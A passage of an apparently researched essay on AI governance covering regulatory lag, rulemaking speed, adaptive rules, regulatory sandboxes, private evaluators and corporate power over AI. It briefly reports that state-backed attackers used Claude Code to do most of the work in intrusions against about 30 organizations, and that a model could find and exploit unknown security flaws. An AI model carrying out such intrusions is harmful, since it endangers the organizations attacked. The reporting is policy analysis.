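In *Making Order* (2007), Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, traces the "law lag" story to Ogburn and raises the deeper objection that it leaves out what law does to bring technology about. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that no ruling on patents would stop scientists from probing the unknown, any more than King Canute could command the tides. This suggested that the court had little influence on research, but Jasanoff points out that the decision in effect recognized a new kind of commodity and opened the way to investment and research with huge consequences. According to the abstract of her 2025-26 lectures at Oxford, seeing law as a follower "profoundly misrepresents" its relationship with technology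 (University of Oxford, *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*).

The fight over training data is a close parallel in AI. If courts decide that training on books and articles is fair use, developers can collect text without paying for it. Otherwise they will have to buy licenses, which small developers may not be able to afford. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the court in the OpenAI litigation that a robust market for such licenses already exists. Copyright law therefore influences who can build a model and what goes into it, and patent and liability law influence other investments in the same way.

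Jasanoff's argument refutes the claim that law only reacts, but it does not show that people get protection in time, and some of her own cases suggest the opposite. In the biotechnology disputes she reviews, US courts tended to favor whoever looked like the innovator, often the side with more money. California's supreme court held that patients do not own their removed cells, so researchers need not share the profits from them. When courts give an industry its property rights early and legislators consider the risks later, law itself increases the lag. The lag is then partly due to the order in which rules are made, which governments can change.

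### How fast US agencies write rules

Congress passes few statutes, but US agencies issue hundreds of binding regulations every year. An agency usually publishes a proposal, invites comments and then publishes a final rule. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that this process had "ossified" since the 1970s, as courts demanded fuller explanations and the White House and Congress added requirements. Many legal scholars agreed, though few had tested the claim.

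Jason and Susan Yackee checked this in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They compared the rules that the Interior Department proposed and issued in this way from 1950 to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990. The department slowed down, finishing about 80% of the earlier proposals within 200 days but only about 40% of the later ones, and it needed roughly two years instead of one to finish 90%. However, it also issued over 50% more rules a year, and it completed almost the same share of its proposals, 88% compared with 89%. Fewer than 1% of the final rules took five years or more.

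Some of the extra time went into explaining decisions. The average final rule from the department's National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In a typical rule from 1959, the department said it had considered "all relevant matters presented" without identifying any of them.

The Yackees reached similar conclusions in two other studies. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up at first. For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), they surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states, and the answers suggested that state agencies issue many rules quickly. Agency leaders may flatter their own agencies, but the federal results do not rely on opinions.

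Richard Pierce, one of the scholars whose view the Yackees were testing, answered in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2014). He objected that they measured from the published proposal, when agencies have already done much of the work because courts expect a proposal to be nearly final. The few studies that include this earlier work found totals of six to eight years. Pierce also objected that most rules are uncontroversial, and that he and his allies had claimed only that the costly, disputed ones get stuck. The Yackees acknowledged that they had left out drafting time and that some rules had stalled for years, but they thought it a mistake to judge the whole system by those rules.

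The two sides are mostly measuring different kinds of rules, and an AI rule could be either kind. A requirement that frontier developers pass an outside test before release would be expensive and bitterly disputed, so Pierce's estimate is the better guide. A technical update to an existing threshold would be more like the Interior Department's routine work. *A Race for the Regs* used federal data from 1997 to 2014 and found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when a statute sets a deadline. But even a rule finished in a year would be slow compared with the current pace of AI progress.

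### What waiting is worth

Waiting can help a legislature because it knows more when it acts. Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, takes this argument from finance in *The Value of Waiting* (2025). A company that might build a factory has what economists call a real option, a right to invest that it does not have to use. If it waits, it may learn that nobody wants the product, and the value of the option is the money it saves by not building. Rinehart thinks regulators hold the same kind of option and give it up when they rush.

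Suppose a legislature thinks there is an even chance that a new AI product is harmful. If it is, it will do $110 million of damage, $10 million of it in the first year. A rule that prevents the damage costs businesses $40 million, which they cannot get back if the product turns out to be harmless. After a year, everybody will know whether the product is harmful.

Passing the rule now prevents $55 million of damage on average and costs $40 million, so it is worth $15 million compared with never having a rule. If the legislature waits, it has a one-half chance of finding the product harmless and spending nothing. Otherwise it passes the rule and prevents the remaining $100 million of damage for $40 million, a gain of $60 million. Waiting is therefore worth $30 million on average, twice as much as acting now.

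More generally, let p be the chance that the product is harmful, C the cost of the rule, and F the damage during the wait if it is harmful. If the rule costs the same later, waiting is better when

(1 − p) × C > p × F

The left side is the expected saving from not imposing a useless rule, here $20 million. The right side is the expected damage in the meantime, here $5 million. Fairly small changes in the assumptions reverse the result:

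| Change to the example | Value of a rule now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 million | $30 million |
| $60 million of the same total damage comes in the first year | $15 million | $5 million |
| The rule costs $80 million after a year because businesses have come to rely on the product | $15 million | $10 million |
| The legislature learns nothing during the year | $15 million | $10 million |
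| Even with proof of harm, there is only a one-in-three chance that the rule passes | $15 million | $10 million |

Irreversible harm changes the answer even though the total damage stays the same, because a later rule cannot undo it. An entrenched industry has a similar effect by making the later rule more expensive, which is Collingridge's worry. Writing for the Technology Liberation Front blog in 2018, Thierer fairly complained that people who share this worry call for early control of new technologies but rarely explain in detail what it should consist of, and without those details nobody can estimate C.

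The last two changes are less familiar and probably matter more for AI. Unlike an investor, who can exercise an option whenever she likes, a legislature may be unable to act, and several federal AI bills have stalled in Congress. A legislature also learns little by waiting if companies do not have to disclose what goes wrong.

The example also assumes that the cost of an early rule can't be recovered. If the legislature could repeal the rule after a year and businesses could recover $30 million of the $40 million, acting now would be worth $30 million, the same as waiting. Dickinson would doubt that repeal is so easy, because he thinks early rules protect established companies, which then have a reason to defend them.

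Rinehart expects critics to say that AI is too dangerous to delay action. He answers that governments already have many tools, including product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. For existential risks, he considers detection more important than prevention. But detection helps only if there is time to act between the warning and the harm. A government may well have that time with a biased hiring tool, which does its damage gradually, but may have none with an engineered virus.

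### Adoption is slower than invention

The harm that can occur during a year's wait depends on how widely people use AI by then. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, even if laboratories improve it much faster. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

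"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. Each stage has its own obstacles. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has to test it on its own patients, connect it to its records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners similarly gained little from electricity when they only replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganized work around many small motors.

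If most harm comes from use, lawmakers should compare their own speed with the speed of adoption. Suppose the number of hospitals that rely on AI for diagnosis doubles every two years. If a law takes two years to pass, that number will have doubled once in that time, even if the models have improved a hundredfold on some benchmark.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only for an estimated 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. Adoption has been quick for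 a technology most people first encountered when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but far slower than the models have improved.

These averages also hide how much faster individuals can adopt AI than organizations can. A hospital needs years to change its procedures, while a patient can ask a chatbot about her medication tonight. The argument from slow adoption is therefore stronger for AI in medicine, courts and factories than for consumer chatbots, which are the subject of many current lawsuits. It is also weak for AI companies themselves, which can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has it.

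Some dangers can arise even when very few people use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese government had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of their targets. Adoption rates are almost useless for judging this kind of risk, or the risk that a few people will use AI to make a biological weapon.

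Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and may find flaws in their software before attackers do. That is true of large software companies. But attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while a repair protects a hospital or a water utility only after its staff install it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect such organizations to change slowly.

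## The case for rules that adapt as fast as AI

Supporters of adaptive governance accept that a fixed AI rule will go out of date, so they think legislators should decide in advance how and when officials will change it. The theoretical argument for this is older than modern AI and comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked what successful regulators, from thermostats to animal nervous systems, have in common. He imagined a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The regulator succeeds if it can get an acceptable outcome whatever the disturbance. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, having few responses limits how well a regulator can do.

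Suppose an agency faces three AI problems, and each of its possible responses solves only one of them:

| Problem | Prosecute users | Restrict access to a model | Fine employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scams | No harm | Scams | Scams |
| Hacking with a new model | Hacking | No harm | Hacking |
| Biased hiring software | Bias | Bias | No harm |

If the agency can only prosecute users, three different outcomes will occur, two of them harmful. If it can also restrict access to a model, it can stop the hacking, which leaves two outcomes. It needs all three responses to prevent harm every time. Ashby proved that if no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, a regulator with c responses to r disturbances must accept at least r/c different outcomes. With logarithms, this becomes

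V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

where V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes. New AI models keep adding rows to the table. If a legislature fixes the columns in a statute, more and more problems will have no matching response, so officials need a way to add some.

The condition about repeated outcomes matters because a broad legal power can deal with many problems at once. If one response can produce the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum falls by log k. The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices is one such response, so people who think existing law covers most of AI could cite Ashby too. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects a popular version of the law, in which a regulator always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances. Its counterexample is a bacterium, which can only speed up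 or slow down its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons.

Ashby wrote that his law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment," because it is a theorem about tables. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it a "limited tautology" and warned that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to control a system. The law cannot show that AI agencies need more powers unless somebody first shows that the agencies' problems and responses fit such a table.

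The inequality also leaves out time, so an agency with all three responses satisfies it even if using any of them takes two years. Ashby came closer to addressing speed when he compared a regulator to a communication channel and said it can correct no more than it can carry. In one of his exercises, a general faces an army whose movements can vary by ten million bits of information a day, but his signallers can send him only 576,000. He cannot counter every move, however good his troops are. An AI agency that depends on a few company reports has a similar problem, which new legal powers won't solve.

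Ashby also showed that a regulator that reacts only to errors cannot be perfect, because it can respond to a disturbance only when some of the effect gets through. He thought such a regulator was often good enough, since small errors can warn of large ones.

### Rules with a review built in

Governments call for reviews of old rules more readily than they conduct them. US presidents from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton told agencies to reexamine their existing regulations, and only one of these efforts left a public record of what agencies did. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programs that had worked. They use the term "planned adaptation" only for cases where a government commits in advance to reconsidering a policy from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

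Of 32 federal initiatives that looked promising, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to change a rule. Some other agencies changed or dropped rules without gathering new evidence.

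The most developed of the five programs covers air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. EPA researchers summarize the science, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and other officials consider whether to change the standard. The EPA has missed the five-year schedule, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it has tightened some standards and relaxed others. It also changed what it measures, from all airborne particles to those under 10 micrometers and later to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones to more disease. The AI equivalent would be to switch from measuring training compute to measuring something closer to the danger, such as hacking ability.

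Aviation shows how a government can update rules in response to accidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the authorities that make the rules. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. By the time of the survey, the board had made well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and authorities had adopted more than 80% of them. A similar board for AI would need access to developers' logs and staff, and its recommendations would still come too late to prevent a harm that happens only once.

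All five programs separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule, which makes it harder for officials to distort the evidence to suit a policy. McCray and colleagues also found that the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies. Some officials complained that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. Agencies also worry about looking weak if they change their minds, and about forcing companies to comply with a rule that may soon be repealed.

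Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, propose something similar for AI. They would set up standing committees inside government, where permanent officials and outside experts review technical progress. The original law would set dates for its revision and give the committees' recommendations a shorter path to becoming binding. Reuel and Undheim do not think soft law is enough, because they want minimum safety standards that companies must meet.

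Reuel and Undheim use the European Union's AI Act as a warning. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the draft sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, so negotiators added a clause for them partway through. If these models had become popular only after the Act passed, they argue, it might have been largely ineffective against the models' risks. The example supports their account of the problem better than their solution, because negotiators made this correction through the ordinary legislative process, and nobody has yet shown that a standing committee would be faster.

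### How much AI changes between reviews

A review schedule limits how out of date a rule can get. Suppose officials review a rule every T months and need another A months to change it. If AI changes in an important way the day after a review, people wait T + A months for a new rule. With that wait as L, the earlier growth formula, 2^(L/D), becomes

2^((T + A)/D)

The table compares four schedules at METR's newest doubling time, 3.6 months, and at its 2025 estimate of seven months.

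| Review | Time to act | Longest wait | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years | 12 months | 36 months | about 1,000 times | 35 times |
| Every year | 6 months | 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| Every 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Every 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

A yearly review would be fast for a government, but at the newest rate it still allows a 32-fold change. A development that comes halfway between two reviews waits 12 months, which allows a tenfold change. On the EPA's five-year cycle, the formula gives a more than 100,000-fold change before anybody acts, though a trend extrapolated that far is unreliable.

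More frequent reviews help only up to a point. If officials need six months to act, AI grows 3.2-fold in that time, even if they notice every change immediately. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, in *Agile AI governance* (2026), want governments and companies to replace periodic audits with continuous monitoring, such as automated attacks that test a model for weaknesses. (Banifatemi works for Cognizant, whose monitoring product the article holds up as an example.) This reduces T to nearly zero but doesn't change A. To shorten A, legislators have to let someone change the rule without a new statute, or decide in advance what will happen.

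The schedule matters most for technical details, such as thresholds and test methods, which age faster than rules about outcomes.

### Who can change the rule

A sunset clause is the simplest adaptive instrument. The law lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it, so they have to review it. This is useful for an early restriction that may turn out to be unnecessary. But a sunset clause also helps a law's opponents, who only have to delay a vote for the law to lapse. Few legislators wanted to end a US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress did not renew it before a government shutdown, and it stayed lapsed until November. An AI safety law with a sunset clause could lapse in the same way.

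Legislators can instead delegate changes to an agency. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties on testing and security. The European Commission can change this threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents EU governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, so the law can cover small but dangerous models. California's SB 53 leaves the equivalent decision to the legislature.

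Delegation works only if the agency uses its power. The Commission may lack staff or fear a trade dispute, and a company can contest every designation. The scientific panel helps because it can put on record a warning that officials then have to address.

A code of practice contains more detail than legislators would want to put in a statute. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts wrote a code that explains this, with input from about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. A company can use the code to show compliance if it follows it, and otherwise must show that its own methods are adequate. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter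 on safety and security.

The EU's AI Office can organize a revision of the code without reopening the Act. The Act also gave companies a reason to take part, because the Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafters had failed to produce an adequate code. Most soft law has no such backing. Gary Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) reports that he and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programs for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure their commitments were met. The programs that worked better had credible indirect enforcement and looked legitimate to the people they covered. In stem cell research, for example, top journals publish work only from scientists who follow agreed standards.

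The weakness of a code is that its drafters need companies to sign it. A developer can threaten not to sign unless the drafters soften a requirement, so the text may end up close to what the leading companies already do.

China puts the details of its AI rules in technical standards, which can be very specific. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes one that implements the country's 2023 rules on generative AI. Developers must write at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Officials can change such numbers quickly, and a company knows whether it has passed. But a model can pass the test and still behave badly on questions that nobody thought to include.

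### Triggers and staged trials

With an if-then threshold, officials decide in advance what will happen when a model reaches a certain ability or causes a certain kind of incident. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that government bodies tie such thresholds to stricter access, independent review or suspension, and review the arrangement every three or six months. Some companies have similar thresholds in their safety frameworks. Thresholds move the debate over how to respond to before an emergency. At the latest doubling time, if officials test models every three months and the safeguard then applies immediately, AI grows at most 1.8-fold between a change and the response.

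The difficulty then is deciding whether the "if" condition has been met. Somebody has to measure the ability, and a developer that runs the test itself decides in effect whether its own duties begin. A company may also design around a threshold that uses a single number. Reuel and Undheim expect developers to split a model into several products that each stay just under the limit. Xavier's triggers are harder to avoid because they can respond to incidents and signs of misuse as well as to capability, but he did not test his framework in practice.

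A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government relaxes some rules for a company in exchange for limits and reporting. Utah began such a trial on October 5, 2026. It lets Nolla Health's AI system prescribe acne medication without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it makes them. After the 500th patient, a physician checks a weekly sample.

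The design is sensible for acne, because it limits the damage while physicians collect evidence, but it reveals less about rare mistakes. If physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit is about 0.6%. A mistake that harms one patient in a thousand would probably not appear in the first 500. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but not for a drug that can kill. The evidence also becomes weaker if the company replaces the model, because physicians approved the old version's decisions. A stronger design would require physicians to approve every decision again after a major update or a serious error.

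The trial is too new to show whether this works. The best-known sandbox, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened to financial technology companies in 2016, has a longer record. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that companies that entered it raised 15% more capital afterward than companies that did not, and were 50% more likely to raise any. This is good evidence that sandboxes help young companies find investors, but it doesn't show whether customers lost less money to bad products, which is the result that matters for using sandboxes as a safety measure. Investors might even prefer a company because it has a friendly relationship with its regulator.

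Sandboxes are also a poor fit for the most capable models. Officials can limit a trial of a prescribing tool to 100 patients and end it if something goes wrong, but they can't test the public release of a model's weights on a small scale, because nobody can take the copies back.

### Licensed private evaluators

Hadfield and Clark think governments alone will never build good enough tools for checking AI. They also object to leaving the task to standards bodies, where company engineers end up deciding questions of value such as what counts as fair. They propose "regulatory markets," in which a government sets an outcome and private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

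The government sets the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it, and requires every AI company in the field to hire one. The company can choose the cheapest or most convenient regulator and switch later. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because the government would suspend or revoke the license of any regulator whose customers missed the required outcome. Officials might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. A private regulator could also change its methods as soon as it found better ones, without a public rulemaking.

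For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A government expert group would license testers whose work justifies "high confidence" that a model does not make it easier for non-state groups to produce dangerous toxins. The group would define "high confidence" and update the definition as attacks improve. This example is harder than the one about cars because a government can count car accidents and trace them to a regulator, but it can't wait to see which tester's customers enable a biological attack. It would have to judge the testers' methods directly, which takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

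Hadfield and Clark admit that a regulatory market may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several customers and must fear losing them. That describes frontier AI fairly well. A regulator with three customers loses a third of its business if one leaves, so it has a strong reason to please all of them. Regulatory markets are more promising for hiring software or medical tools, which many companies build.

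Weak public oversight would be just as damaging. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite two failures as warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed years of underfunded supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration. How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, advises against rewarding them only for the violations they catch. Companies would behave well whenever regulators looked hard, leaving the regulators with no violations to be rewarded for. The paper instead favors paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have found.

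California has now built part of such a market. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a system of independent organizations to verify AI models, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*, and in Hadfield and Clark's design that requirement creates the demand. California is also due to certify verifiers only by 2028, well over a year after the signing, which is slow for a system meant to keep up with AI.

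An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. At the latest doubling time, AI capability grows about tenfold between audits, so the public can learn more from an audit about a developer's procedures than about its latest model.

The independence of AI evaluators is already a practical problem. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI paid for the AI credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). This doesn't mean that METR was lenient, but few nonprofits could turn down such help and still do the work. A government could collect a fee from every developer and pay the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was examining.

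The other problem is the quality of the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A certificate may reassure customers, and perhaps judges, even if the test behind it was poor. Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about such pitfalls, although California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

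### Objections to adaptive rules

Businesses dislike rules that keep changing. A developer plans a large training run many months ahead, and a new threshold could add duties after it has spent the money. McCray and colleagues suspect that regulated companies would often rather have a poor rule than an unstable one. Reuel and Undheim propose publishing timetables and reasons for changes, and allowing periods in which both the old and the new rule are valid. This would make the process of changing rules predictable, though not their content. But a transition period lengthens the time to act. If a yearly review with six months of drafting also gives companies six months to adjust, the longest wait rises from 18 months to 24, and the possible growth in that time rises from 32-fold to about a hundredfold. Officials could keep long transitions for ordinary requirements and use short ones for urgent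 dangers.

In the United States, courts may also limit what agencies can change. For 40 years, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The case began when a fisheries agency required herring boat owners to pay for the observers their boats had to carry, although the statute did not clearly allow it. An agency that made AI developers pay for outside evaluators under an equally unclear law could expect a similar lawsuit.

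Adaptive governance is still possible after *Loper Bright*, because the court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion within limits Congress sets. A statute that lets an agency revise the compute threshold every six months is therefore much safer from legal challenge than one that directs an agency to deal with AI risks and leaves the rest open. However, Congress would have to pass that statute first. The ruling is a bigger problem for agencies that want to stretch old laws to cover new AI, so it weakens the argument that existing law is enough.

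Frequent revision could also make governments more dependent on AI companies. Reuel and Undheim observe that most AI expertise is in industry and that much of it is out of date within months. Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby, and a small consumer group may be able to afford to contest a rule once but not every year. McCray and colleagues think this may be why public-interest groups have not campaigned for planned adaptation. The best protection in their survey comes from the National Academies, the US scientific bodies that have revised nutrition standards for decades. Government agencies pay for this work but cannot choose the panel members or approve the draft reports. An AI committee could follow the same rules, and companies could give it evidence but not vote.

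The last worry is that governments will use their flexibility only to loosen rules. Companies notice the cost of a rule immediately and have lobbyists to complain about it, while the people it protects may never know that it does. Utah's pilot moves only from more physician review to less. When the EU amended its AI Act, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, although through new legislation rather than one of the Act's adaptive clauses.

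Congress told the EPA to set air quality standards that protect health and gave it a deadline for each review, so the agency could not choose whether to review the evidence. When it missed a deadline, outsiders could get a court order requiring it to proceed. Most proposals for adaptive AI governance contain far more detail on how experts should advise officials than on what happens if officials ignore them. Suing over a missed review would be slow, but a right to sue would let people outside the companies and the agency start a change.

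## The case that companies will steer AI more than governments

Adaptive rules would help officials respond sooner, but officials would still be responding to decisions developers had already made. People who expect companies to steer AI think this order matters more than the speed of the response. A company decides what to build and who may use it, and a government then accepts the result or tries to change it.

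### The technopolar thesis

The best-known version of this view comes from Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), he argued that governments had been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years, and that a handful of technology companies were starting to rival them. One of his examples was the response to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Without orders from any official, Facebook and Twitter suspended the president's accounts, and Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the president's supporters.

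Bremmer called such a world "technopolar," by analogy with a bipolar world of two great powers. He described three possible futures. Governments might reassert themselves and make companies serve national goals, companies might break free of national borders, or a technical elite might take over providing public goods. He did not think governments would inevitably be eclipsed.

Two years later, Bremmer applied the idea to AI in *The AI power paradox* (2023), written with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the developer Inflection AI. They wrote that outside China, a few companies controlled what AI models could do, who could use them, how and where. They predicted that for at least the next few years, these companies' decisions would largely determine AI's course "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do."

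Bremmer and Suleyman based their reasoning partly on the pacing problem. The European Union took a decade or more to regulate online platforms, and AI moves faster. They also thought governments would not try very hard to slow AI down, because the United States and China each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology. They concluded that AI companies should attend international summits and sign the agreements. Suleyman's own company stood to gain from being included, but he and Bremmer also said that voluntary pledges were no substitute for binding law.

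The prediction was too strong. In June 2026, less than three years after the essay, a US order took two Anthropic models offline, which changed what a leading developer could sell.

By then Bremmer had revised his view. *The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) opens with the war in Ukraine, where Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with Starlink satellites in 2022. Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. But Bremmer conceded that none of his three futures had arrived. China's government had taken full control of its technology companies, while in the United States technology leaders were shaping policy from inside the government. Musk had helped pay for Donald Trump's election and was overseeing cuts to the agencies that regulated his companies.

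Bremmer argues that this changed because AI, rockets and similar technologies, unlike the early internet platforms, need government support to grow. That gave executives who had once hoped to escape the state a reason to capture it. In a shorter article that week, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer described the result as a fusion of state and corporate power.

The revised thesis describes the United States in 2025 better, but it weakens the claim that companies matter more than governments, because companies would have no reason to capture a government that had lost its power. It is also harder to test, since a government order could reflect public authority or the wishes of a favored company. Bremmer warned that the alliance might fray, and it did within a month. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and in early June Trump threatened to cancel the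 contracts of Musk's companies.

### Money, chips and people

Companies' most visible advantage is money. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, much of it for AI data centers. By comparison, the White House asked Congress for about $3.3 billion for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025, and the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. The four companies' planned spending is over 40 times those two requests combined.

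This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' lead, because it sets their spending on buildings and chips against government research programs, and some of the buildings serve ordinary cloud customers. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year and could match the companies if Congress wanted it to, so their lead in capital is partly a political choice. Catching up would still take years, because the government would have to wait for chips, power lines and buildings.

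The money has put most large AI computers in private hands. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems built since 2019 and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% by 2025. The data probably cover only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and secret government systems would be missing, but other evidence fits the trend. Epoch AI, which published the data, estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. El Capitan, the US nuclear weapons program's supercomputer and the world's fastest in 2025 rankings, draws about 30 megawatts.

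AI researchers and model development have shifted toward companies. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that the share of new North American AI PhDs taking industry jobs rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, and that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They worried that companies would choose research topics for profit, leaving nobody able to build or check alternatives in the public interest. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

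Pay makes this hard to reverse. The normal US civil service scale ends just below $200,000 a year, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But a government can test a model without employing the people who build it, and Britain has hired enough specialists to do that well, provided the developer gives them access.

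Companies' access to their own models is the hardest of these advantages for governments to overcome. A government can buy chips and raise salaries, but it can't study a model it doesn't know exists. Outside evaluators such as METR see a developer's internal data only when the developer agrees. Anthropic's most consequential release decision of 2026 concerned a model that at first only its own staff could use.

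### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, the company held a 24-hour internal safety review before letting staff use an early version widely on February 24, a step it had never taken before. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown security flaws without human help.

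On April 7, six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, and gave access to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic restricted them to cybersecurity work and offered up to $100 million in free use. By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

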